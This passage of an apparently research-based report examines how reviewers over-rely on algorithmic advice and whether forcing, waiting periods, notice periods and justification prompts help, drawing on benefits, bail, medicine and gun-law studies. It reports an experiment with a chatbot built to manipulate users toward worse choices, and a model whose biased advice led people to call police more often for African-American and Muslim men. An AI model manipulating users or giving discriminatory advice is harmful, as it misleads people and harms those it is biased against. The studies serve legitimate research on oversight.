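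Biased recommendations led to biased decisions. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, the first ratio would mean calling the police for about 40 percent of African-American men in the same situation. The recommendations influenced participants without expertise in the same way, with ratios of 1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men.

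Biased flags had no detectable effect of this kind, but the estimates are imprecise. For African-American men, the clinicians' results don't rule out a bias as large as the one that recommendations produced. The difference between flags and recommendations is much clearer in how far people followed the model's advice to call the police. A biased recommendation nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would call them, while a biased flag made no detectable difference.

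A drawback of flags is that people may also ignore the good ones. When the model was unbiased, clinicians still followed its flags to some extent, but there was no detectable sign that the other participants did. The experiment measured whether race and religion affected decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, so it can't show how much useful advice people ignored. The summaries also stated race openly, which may have made participants wary of their own prejudice in a way that a name or an accent would not.

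Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the same kind of problem, biased AI advice about mental health emergencies, in *Scientific Reports*. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, reports that forcing did not reduce the bias in people's decisions in their study.

One likely reason is that even a careful reviewer can't see the mistake in a biased recommendation. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was visible on the plate. But a recommendation to call the police for a distressed African-American man may look defensible even to someone who studies the summary for an hour. It is biased because the model would have recommended medical help for a white man in the same situation, and the reviewer never sees that case. Flags avoid this problem because they leave the choice of action to the reviewer. Changing what a biased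 tool displays may therefore protect decisions better than adding a delay before it. An even better option is to test the tool for bias before anyone uses it, by comparing its advice on cases that differ only in race or religion.

### Asking a better question

Forcing can also direct people's attention to a particular weakness in the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as one based on a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan of the steps it would follow and a draft. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

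The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. As in the meal experiment, users' opinions didn't match the results, since they thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

A caseworker could answer a similar question about a fraud flag. A tool's report of a large undeclared income rests on the assumption that all the earnings belong to the claimant, and checking that assumption could expose a mix-up in the database. The method gives the caseworker something specific to check, but nobody has shown that it carries over from writing tasks to benefit claims.

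A poorly chosen task can take attention away from the advice. In *AI Watchdog*'s experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer them. Those who had no protection went along with it 71.7 percent of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 percent, but when people also had to write a reply to the warning, it had no detectable benefit. Writing may have used up the attention they needed for the chatbot's message, though the researchers did not test this explanation. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and it does not show whether writing down reasons improves decisions in general.

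Leaving gaps in an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Explanations that gave only part of the reasoning reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial explanations reduce overreliance less than full ones do. If that is right, a designer who has a good full explanation should show it.

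### Having the right answer and keeping it

These results make more sense if the catch rate is divided into two parts. For a yes-or-no decision, call a the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. Call k the share of those correct answers that the reviewer keeps after seeing the tool's advice. If reviewers rarely leave a wrong answer that the tool supports, then approximately

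catch rate = a × k

The meal task had more than two options, but its figures illustrate the idea. When the AI's advice was wrong, people working without it were right on about 49 percent of the questions, which is the value of a. People given plain explanations were right on 8 percent, as if they had kept only about a sixth of the correct answers they would have found alone. With forcing, it was as if they had kept a little over half.

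Requiring a pause or a first answer mainly affects *k*. It doesn't raise *a* unless the reviewer uses the time to find out something new. It is therefore most promising where the reviewer can see the tool's errors, for example by spotting a missing ingredient in a photograph or an outdated income figure in a claimant's file. If the caseworkers in the benefits office see only a risk score, *a* may be close to zero.

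To catch wrong AI advice, a person needs expertise in the particular cases the tool gets wrong, which can differ from general skill. A doctor who is better than the AI at recognising rare murmurs can help even if the AI is more accurate overall. An expert who has trouble with the same recordings the AI gets wrong will often make the same mistakes, and will feel reassured when the two agree.

Keeping more first answers isn't enough either, because some of them are wrong. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office, working alone, would correctly reject 60 of the 100 wrong flags and mistakenly reject 180 of the 900 right ones. If a decide-first design leads them to keep an additional quarter of all the first answers that conflict with the tool, they catch 15 more wrong flags but override 45 more right ones. The design improves accuracy only if most of the additional first answers they keep are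 right.

Whether they can manage that depends on how well their trust in the tool matches its record. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had an accuracy figure from testing, but nothing on the screen showed that it no longer applied. An office could show caseworkers how often the tool has recently been wrong about similar claims. Plain warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people, some of them advised by a biased AI, classified tissue samples and later worked without advice. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. A warning takes less time than a pause on every case, although people might stop noticing one they see every day.

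Hospitals can also use doctors' first answers to detect a failing AI. Suppose again that a doctor alone is right 75 percent of the time and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, their answers will conflict on about 30 of every 100 recordings. If the AI gets every recording wrong, they will conflict on about 75. A hospital that recorded first answers, even for a random sample of patients, could notice that increase within days and check the system, while each doctor might still think they had misheard the recordings.

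## Do waiting periods improve decisions, and what do they cost those who wait?

Outside software, people have long used waits much longer than 30 seconds to prevent rash choices. Some US states make handgun buyers wait several days for the weapon, and many countries let shoppers cancel certain purchases within a set time. If waiting a few days can stop a gun buyer from shooting someone, a similar wait might stop an official from taking away someone's home because a tool recommended it, but the comparison only works if the buyer and the official are making the same kind of mistake.

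### Handgun waiting periods

States have adopted and dropped handgun waiting periods at different times, so researchers can compare the change in deaths in a state that altered its law with the change in other states over the same years. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, did this for every change between 1970 and 2014. The waits were typically two to seven days. They estimate that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so people who couldn't get a gun at once don't seem to have switched weapons.

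The Brady Act, a federal law, allowed a second test. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required a background check and a five-day wait to buy a handgun from a licensed dealer, and 19 states had a waiting period only because of it. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17 percent. But the Act introduced background checks along with the waits, so this estimate depends on separating their effects statistically. Without adjusting for background checks, the estimate was about 10 percent and could have been due to chance.

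The effect on suicide was less certain. In the main estimates, waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. That reduction disappeared when Luca and colleagues allowed for each state's long-run trend and for economic and demographic changes, while the reduction in homicides remained.

Later research has instead mostly found stronger evidence for an effect on suicide than on homicide. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides and no significant change in homicides. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated reductions of only 2 percent in gun suicides and 1 percent in gun homicides five years after a state adopted a wait. Their plausible range for homicides runs from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes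 the earlier 17 percent estimate. However, they assumed from the start that a single law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20 percent, which pulls their estimates towards zero.

Two studies from 2026 find larger effects on suicide. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015, and Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that handgun suicides over the next four years were about 30 percent higher than other states' records would predict. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county death records from 1959 to 2019 and found that adopting a wait reduced gun suicides by 12 percent. They also found that after states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent and suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 percent. There is no obvious way for repealing a gun law to increase suicides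 by other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states.

The research organisation RAND (2026) has reviewed 207 studies of gun laws. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate, which is below its top rating. It is reasonable to believe that these waits prevent some suicides, but they probably prevent fewer homicides than the 17 percent figure implies.

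### Why a wait can work

The usual explanation is that some emotions are strong but brief. Luca and colleagues mention anger and suicidal impulses, and cite research finding that domestic violence rose 10 percent after the local football team unexpectedly lost. Someone who wants a gun that evening but can't get it until the following week may no longer want to hurt anyone by then.

Other findings fit this explanation. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, studied a six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, which suggests that some people who would have bought on impulse never bought at all. Homicide rates were also 3 percent lower in those states during the surge.

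The wait also has to be hard to avoid. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, where people could not easily drive there to buy a gun.

But a waiting period for buying a gun can save a life without changing anyone's mind, because the opportunity to use the weapon may pass before the buyer gets it. An office that waits three days before ending someone's rent support can't count on a similar effect. The claimant will lose the support on the fourth day unless somebody reconsiders the case or learns something new.

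### Delay in bargaining experiments

Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether people change their minds. Economists often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People usually reject very low offers even though this costs them money, and many researchers think anger is part of the reason.

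In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that people accepted low offers far more often after a short delay. In their experiment, 168 students at Maastricht University divided 10 euros in pairs, with one student making an offer and the other responding. Half of the responders could answer immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The others saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire, and then answered. The delay raised acceptance of 1-euro offers from zero to 66 percent, and of 2-euro offers from 16 to 75 percent. Grimm and Mengel used three different questionnaires, including one with trivial questions such as favourite colour, and found no sign that the questions mattered. However, each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers.

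A much longer wait had less effect in a large internet experiment that Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz report in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*. Responders playing for cash kept rejecting unfair offers after a 24-hour cooling-off period. Other responders played for lottery tickets that could win large prizes, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes. These responders rejected fewer unfair offers to begin with, and the wait reduced their rejections further.

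One possible reading is that people reconsider when they personally have a lot to lose. That would be discouraging for decision aids, because a caseworker's own home is not at risk when they decide about a claimant's.

It is also unclear whether accepting a bad offer is the better decision. The students who waited gained a euro or two, but let the other player keep an unfair share. A caseworker annoyed by an unfair recommendation might be more willing to override it while still annoyed. In that case, a cooling-off period could increase overreliance.

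### Caseworkers and judges

A caseworker approving the fortieth fraud flag of the day may agree with the tool because it is usually right, the queue is long, or nothing on the screen looks wrong. They are unlikely to be acting on a passing emotion. Their reasons will still apply after a weekend's wait, and with the same flag and file in front of them, they will probably make the same decision.

Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office miss 70 of the 100 wrong flags, and bad temper explains seven of those misses. A cooling-off period that only calms tempers can then prevent at most seven misses. The other 63 claimants still lose their money, just a few days later, and the caseworkers may feel more confident about the decision because of the wait.

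Some decisions about people seem to depend on how the decision-maker feels that day. Angelova and colleagues, for example, found that the bail judges they studied became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated violent case. A head teacher might be similarly tempted to be harsh when deciding whether to expel a pupil on the afternoon of a fight, as might a manager deciding whether to dismiss an employee over a video that spread online that morning. Child welfare supervisors may be readier to remove children from their families in the week after a child's death makes the news. In each case, a high score from a tool could confirm what the reviewer already wants to do.

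A cooling-off period is most promising for such decisions, but the bail study didn't test one. It would have to last longer than the emotion, and fear may last longer than anger. A judge who worries about appearing in the newspaper for releasing the wrong person will still worry three days later, especially if the newspapers are still covering the earlier case. Giving the decision to a judge who had not heard that case might work better than waiting.

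Bail also has an obvious problem, which is that the defendant may spend the judge's cooling-off period in jail.

### What waiting does to people

People who apply for US disability insurance have to show that they can't do substantial work, so they have good reason to stay out of work until the government decides. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) studies the harm this does by using differences in how fast examiners process claims. An applicant whose claim goes to a slow examiner waits longer for reasons unrelated to their health. Just comparing long waits with short ones would not reveal the harm, because the slowest cases might involve the sickest applicants.

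Autor and colleagues found that these longer waits significantly reduced applicants' employment and earnings in the years after the decision. Applicants whom the government first turned down waited far longer, spending an average of more than 15 additional months on appeals. Earlier researchers had not separated the effect of this delay from the effect of receiving benefits. Taking both into account, Autor and colleagues estimate that the application process reduces later employment among borderline applicants twice as much as previous work suggested.

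Asylum seekers are even less able to plan while they wait, because they don't know whether they can stay in the country. *When lives are put on hold* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence, 2016) compared refugees who applied in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004 and whose waits differed for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. The study covered 17,360 applicants, according to Economics Observatory, a website that explains economic research. The average wait was 665 days, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold*. Each additional year of waiting made refugees less likely to have a job afterwards. Economics Observatory adds that long uncertainty can harm refugees' mental health and leave them less motivated to look for work once they have permission to stay.

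The harm caused by a wait also depends on what people may do during it. Germany used to bar asylum seekers from working for a fixed time after they arrived, until a court ruling led the government to shorten the ban. Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2017) compared refugees who arrived under the longer and shorter bans. Five years after the change, employment was about 20 percentage points lower among those who had to wait seven months longer to work. The gap took up to ten years to close. The ban wasn't meant to give anyone time to deliberate, so better decisions couldn't offset the harm.

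All these waits lasted months or years. A three-day cooling-off period would do far less harm to most people, but it may not be harmless. If an office added three days to each of 1,000 decisions, claimants would together wait more than eight extra years. Some of them would need the money that week, and many would already have waited a long time.

Time in jail is the most harmful kind of wait. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the largely random assignment of cases to judges, as Angelova and colleagues later did. Detention made conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Someone who could go home by accepting a deal has a strong reason to accept it, even if a court might have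 acquitted them.

Detention also prevented some missed court dates and some crimes before trial, but it had no detectable effect on crime in the longer run. The study found weaker evidence that detention reduced formal employment. It compares detention with release, so it doesn't measure the harm done by each additional day. But a judge who holds a defendant in jail while carefully considering whether to detain them may already be causing some of the harm that the extra care was meant to prevent.

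### Waiting for a decision and waiting for it to take effect

An office can instead decide promptly and delay the consequences by giving a notice period. Suppose the benefits office tells a claimant that it intends to end their rent support in two weeks, explains why, and keeps paying in the meantime. The claimant knows what to expect and has time to send a letter from their employer showing that the tool used the wrong income. If the office spent those two weeks deliberating before telling the claimant anything, the claimant could not correct the mistake.

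For someone who stands to lose a benefit, a job or a home, the evidence favours a notice period over a longer wait for the decision. The harm in the disability and asylum studies came from prolonged uncertainty and time out of work, and a notice period can avoid much of both if the person keeps the benefit, job or home while it runs. It also brings in new facts, which waiting alone does not. This is an inference from separate studies, since none of the researchers directly compared the two.

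The handgun laws are similar in that the wait comes after the buyer has chosen the gun and before they receive it. But those laws work only on the person making the decision. A notice period can work even if the caseworker never reconsiders, as long as the claimant objects and somebody reads the objection.

Whether a notice period is worthwhile can depend on how many claimants object. Suppose rent support is $250 a week and caseworkers uphold all 1,000 flags, 100 of which are wrong. Two weeks' notice then costs the office $450,000, because it pays another $500 to each of the 900 claimants whose support it was right to end. If wrongly losing a home does $20,000 worth of harm, at least 23 of the 100 wrongly flagged claimants must object successfully to justify that cost. If only five do, the notice period prevents $100,000 worth of harm. Cigna expected a similarly small share of its patients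 to appeal.

The calculation undervalues notice periods, because the $450,000 pays rent for people who might otherwise become homeless immediately. Still, if the letter arrives late or is hard to understand, the notice period would be little more than a delay. Phoning the claimant to ask about the specific income figure would probably help more.

The office should also let people object as soon as they hear the news. Grimm and Mengel suggest that public administrations sometimes announce bad news on Friday afternoons because people can't react until Monday, when they may be calmer. Their experiment gives some reason to think this works, so an agency could use a cooling-off period to wear down justified anger and then treat the small number of objections as a sign that its decisions were fair.

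Notice periods do little for people who are asking for something they don't yet have. If the insurer leaves things as they are, a patient waiting for an operation still goes without it, and the same applies to someone seeking disability benefits or asylum. A quick decision is usually better for these people, which is a good reason for California's deadlines on insurers. Where a decision has to take months, the office can reduce the harm by granting part of the request provisionally. The German results are a strong argument for letting asylum seekers work while they wait.

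Some harmful decisions can't wait. A child welfare office that believes a parent may seriously injure a child tonight can't give two weeks' notice before acting. But it can act at once and schedule a review within the next few days, when the parent has had a chance to respond and the supervisor is no longer deciding during an emergency.

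## Does having to give reasons improve decisions?

A claimant can object more effectively if the office explains its decision. A justification prompt, a text box where the caseworker must give reasons, can supply that explanation. Supporters also hope that caseworkers who expect to explain a decision will think harder while making it. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly without AI, and their results depend heavily on who will read the reasons and when the writer learns that they will be read.

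### When expecting to explain helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people behave when they expect to justify themselves to others. This expectation can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reach their judgments and has a legitimate reason to ask.

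People who know what their audience thinks can just say what it wants to hear. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and snap back when the audience has gone. People who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into justifying it, which can make them more rigid. People have more reason to look for weaknesses in their own argument when they haven't yet decided and can't guess what the audience thinks.

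A typical justification prompt meets few of these conditions. It appears after the caseworker has chosen an answer, and the likely reader is a manager who may have bought the tool and would prefer people to follow it. An office could do better by telling caseworkers in advance that an experienced colleague may ask how they reached a decision. It could also collect their reasons before showing them the tool's flag, as in a decide-first design.

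In experiments, requiring people to justify their decisions has had mixed effects on discrimination. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes one in which students favoured their own group less when they knew they would have to justify how they divided rewards. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, a paper on screening job applicants, cites two studies in which people who had to answer for their ratings showed more age bias than people who didn't. This may be because raters choose whatever they expect their audience to find defensible, and some may expect an employer to prefer younger applicants.

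According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces bias only when people are biased because they neglect relevant information or don't pay attention to their own reasoning. A caseworker who expects to be asked about a decision might therefore notice a payslip they would otherwise have skipped.

### Judging the process or the outcome

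An office can hold caseworkers accountable for whether their decisions proved right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). Process accountability seems fairer, because outcomes depend partly on luck. It is also more practical when nobody learns whether the decision was right, as in many bail cases.

Judging people on how they decide (process accountability) doesn't always produce better decisions than judging them on their results (outcome accountability). *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability worked better in simple tasks, where each clue counted separately, but had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others.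 Many decisions about people are complex in this way. For example, the meaning of a missed appointment depends on whether the claimant has an undeclared job or was in hospital that week.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found that having to justify how they made a judgment affected people's confidence, but not their accuracy or the strategies they used. If the same happened in a benefits office, caseworkers would write more explanation in their files and might feel more or less confident in their decisions, but they would not make better ones.

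### The antibiotic trial

The strongest field evidence comes from a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial and its follow-up. The researchers wanted doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as acute bronchitis. All 248 clinicians, at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, received education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one or more of three measures, or to none, for 18 months.

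One measure suggested other treatments on the screen. Another used a monthly email to compare each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with those of the best prescribers. The third was a justification prompt. A doctor who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the doctor typed nothing, the record showed "no justification given". If the doctor cancelled the order, no note was added.

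| Share of these visits with an antibiotic prescription | Start of trial | End of trial | Fall beyond the control group's | A year after the measures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 8.8% |
| Justification prompt | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 6.3% |

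The prompt reduced prescribing, but most of the fall in its group would probably have happened anyway, because prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group. In a smaller pilot of the same measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across the pilot as a whole, but the researchers found no significant link between any of the measures and the fall. An office that introduced a justification prompt and only compared the months before and after could easily credit the prompt with a change that had other causes.

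Much of the prompts' effect had disappeared a year after they stopped. The follow-up analysis, which used a slightly different calculation, put the justification group's prescribing rate 8.1 percentage points below the control group's when the measures ended. A year later, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant, but doctors who had received comparisons with their peers still prescribed significantly less than the control group. The researchers suggested that doctors may quickly have noticed when the prompts stopped appearing, while the comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of doctors' self-image.

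The trial also can't show that writing a reason made doctors better at telling good prescriptions from bad ones. It measured only visits for which the guidelines advised against antibiotics, so prescribing less was always an improvement. Doctors may have thought more carefully, or they may just have wanted to avoid the typing and an embarrassing note in the record. Either would reduce unnecessary prescriptions, but the difference matters for fraud flags that are sometimes wrong, because a caseworker who wants to avoid an embarrassing note will not override the wrong ones.

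### Police officers and chatbot users

Asking for a particular kind of reason might encourage better thinking. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* with 293 current and future German police officers, most still in training. The officers read about a real Dutch case in which a court wrongly convicted a man of attacking two children in a park. The first documents made the man look guilty, including his confession and an earlier sexual approach to another boy.

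Some officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against that person. Others described two possible versions of what had happened. All of them then received new evidence that the man had left work so late that he had at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Within each group, half listed ways this evidence supported their first analysis, and half listed ways it contradicted that analysis.

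The instructions made no difference to how guilty the officers thought the man was. The four groups gave average ratings between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower was more accurate. But the instructions did seem to affect what the officers proposed the police should do next. Those who had looked for contradictions were more likely to suggest steps that could prove an assumption wrong, and those who had described possible events were more likely to suggest collecting evidence that wasn't about one suspect.

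This second result is encouraging but uncertain. Two people who independently classified a sample of the proposed steps agreed only slightly more than half the time. When Lenz and colleagues analyzed only the officers who had followed instructions, both improvements shrank and could have been due to chance. The experiment also does not test whether a text box helps, because every officer had to justify the guilt rating in writing.

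Lenz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Maegherman and colleagues varied the instructions they gave people deciding whether a defendant was guilty of murder. They told people to justify their decision, spell out their reasoning or try to disprove the decision. The instructions did not change how guilty people thought the defendant was, but those who spelled out their reasoning or tried to disprove their decision gave more consideration to evidence of innocence. On a form, the question "What would show that this decision is wrong?" therefore seems more likely to help than "Why did you decide this?" It would help most where the reviewer can act on the answer. For example, a detective can check the suspect's alibi the next day, but a caseworker who has to close the file this afternoon may have no later step in which to use the answer.

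Asking people to write may also weaken a warning that already works. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people went along with the manipulative chatbot 71.7 percent of the time without a warning and 53.7 percent of the time with a plain warning. In a choice between two real hotels, for example, the chatbot favoured the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without a warning chose it, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the plain warning. People who also had to type a reply to each warning went along with the chatbot 63.0 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from either the plain warning or no warning.

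The replies may have become a chore. The software's average error rates imply that each person in this group had to answer about 13 warnings during 28 messages from the chatbot. Nearly a third of those warnings came on messages that the researchers had not designed to be manipulative. The software accepted any reply, even a single letter. Nobody would question participants about their replies, and their decisions affected only their own imaginary trip and presentation. A caseworker who knows that a claimant and a tribunal will read the reasons might write them more carefully.

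### Who has to explain

Many systems require reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool. Similarly, the antibiotic prompt required doctors to explain themselves only when they prescribed against the guideline.

This arrangement can improve accuracy by discouraging weak overrides. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office override 40 of the 100 wrong flags and 60 of the 900 right ones, which gives 880 correct decisions. The office then requires a ten-minute form for overrides only, and caseworkers stop making the overrides they feel least sure about. If they drop 15 correct overrides and 40 mistaken ones, the office makes 905 correct decisions. Given the bail judges' poor record of overruling their tool, this is a serious argument for making overrides harder.

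But the form also lowers the catch rate from 40 to 25 percent, so it can increase total harm even while making the office more accurate. If the flags decide who loses rent support, and the harms are the same as before ($20,000 for wrongly ending it and $3,000 for wrongly continuing it), the 15 lost catches cause $300,000 of harm, while the 40 avoided mistakes prevent only $120,000.

Requiring the same form for all 1,000 decisions would remove the incentive to agree with the tool, but it would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job, and caseworkers would be tempted to paste in the same sentence each time. Requiring reasons for overrides and for a random sample of agreements would take less time. The office could also require reasons for every decision to end someone's support, whatever the tool recommended, and keep the form short enough that people can fill it in properly.

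The effect of asking for reasons only when people disagree also depends on what happens to those who do. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without cash bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason. *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society report on Kentucky and Virginia, found that many judges ignored the recommendations that came with the scores, even though the law should have made leniency the easy choice.

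Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that the law substantially changed the bail that Kentucky's judges set but led to only a small increase in releases. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised those who ignored them. Without such follow-up, having to give a reason places little burden on a judge who can simply write "flight risk".

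In a 2019 paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Her own study found no effect on racial disparities in detention after she allowed for different trends across regions. Both findings can be true, because Albright's concerns the bail that judges set and Stevenson's concerns who stayed in jail.

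Recording each override would at least let a court look for such a pattern, but somebody would have to read the records. Kentucky still gives its judges a risk score, now from the Public Safety Assessment, according to a Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) presentation.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview and personal data. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the profile if they gave a reason, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the system was objective.

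The Polish figure doesn't include how many of the profiles were wrong, so it can't be used to work out how many errors the clerks missed. It does suggest that a right to override is of little use to someone who is short of time and worried about their boss. Kentucky's judges had less to fear, so they might treat a required text box as a formality, while the clerks might see the same box as a warning.

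A manager can create the same pressure with a performance target. STAT, which followed Walter's case, also reported that NaviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in nursing homes close to the length its algorithm predicted, at first within 3 percent and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. Employees who strayed too far from the target risked discipline or dismissal. The target applied to average stays, not to each patient, but every longer stay counted against the employee. The company said the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions, but the target still gave employees a personal reason not to write down that they thought a patient needed another week.

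Asking people why they disagree with a tool can help developers learn where it goes wrong. *When Nudges Don’t Budge* describes alerts that encouraged American doctors to stop certain medicines and let them leave a comment. The alerts appeared 67,412 times between 2016 and 2023, and doctors commented on 1.15 percent of them. The most common theme, in 308 of the 779 comments, was disagreement with the guideline behind the alert, often because it did not suit the patient. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, a study of why alerts about diabetes medicines failed, adds that some alerts came at the wrong point in the doctor's work and that some patients resisted the change. Developers could use comments like these to fix the alerts, but they can't assume that the same problems occurred in the 99 percent of cases where doctors left no comment.

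A trial now under way combines a predictive tool with a requirement to give reasons. According to its published plan, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, software identifies patients with an elevated risk of overdose, and doctors must justify certain orders for them, such as a high dose of an opioid or an opioid together with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Doctors don't have to justify refusing an opioid. If prescriptions fall, the researchers will also need to check whether patients who needed pain relief went without it.

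### Reasons for the person who appeals

Written reasons can help people challenge a decision even if they don't improve the original decision. A claimant who is told only "Our system identified irregularities in your claim" doesn't know what to dispute. If the notice says "You did not declare $900 that you earned from a cleaning company in March", the claimant can reply that they have never worked there, and whoever hears the appeal knows which record to check. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons, and to a hearing, before an agency cut off their benefits.

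Giving specific reasons could also determine whether a notice period is worthwhile. In the earlier example, giving two weeks' notice before ending rent support cost $450,000, which was justified only if at least 23 of the 100 wrongly flagged claimants objected successfully. If a vague letter led to 5 successful objections and a specific one led to 25, the specific letter would prevent another $400,000 of harm and justify the notice period.

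The reasons must be the real ones, though. A caseworker who upheld a flag because the tool raised it may later search the file for a better-sounding reason, such as a late form. The claimant then prepares an appeal about the form, while the mistaken earnings record that caused the flag stays in the database. Walter's case was unusual because NaviHealth's assessments cited the algorithm's estimate, so anyone who wanted to challenge the decision could dispute that estimate.

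An office could reduce this problem by dividing the form in two. The software would fill in the first part with the tool's output and the records behind it, and the caseworker would fill in the second with what they had checked and what they found. An entry such as "I checked nothing else" would be embarrassing, but an appeal tribunal would learn more from it than from a paragraph of made-up reasons.

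### Reasons drafted by AI

A language model can now read a claimant's file and write a fluent justification in seconds. This may be an improvement for the claimant, because many official letters are badly written and a model can explain a decision in plain words and in the claimant's language.

When an AI model drafts the reasons, the caseworker may lose the benefit of writing them. If writing reasons helps, it is presumably because the writer has to find the evidence and may notice that it is weak. A caseworker who receives a recommendation with a finished argument for it can approve both at once. If the model would write an equally smooth letter for either decision, the caseworker also can't tell from the letter whether the decision is wrong.

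*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people feel less responsible for a judgment when they can say "the model suggested it" and the rules don't specify who has to check it. Clear expectations about review could counter this by reminding people of their responsibility before they finish. The paper offers this as a theory of how accountability works and doesn't show that AI drafts make decisions worse.

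AI drafts also make careless reviews harder to spot. An auditor can easily see when a caseworker has pasted the same sentence into 200 files. But a model can write a different paragraph for each file, with details of the claimant's life, even if the caseworker never opened any of the files.

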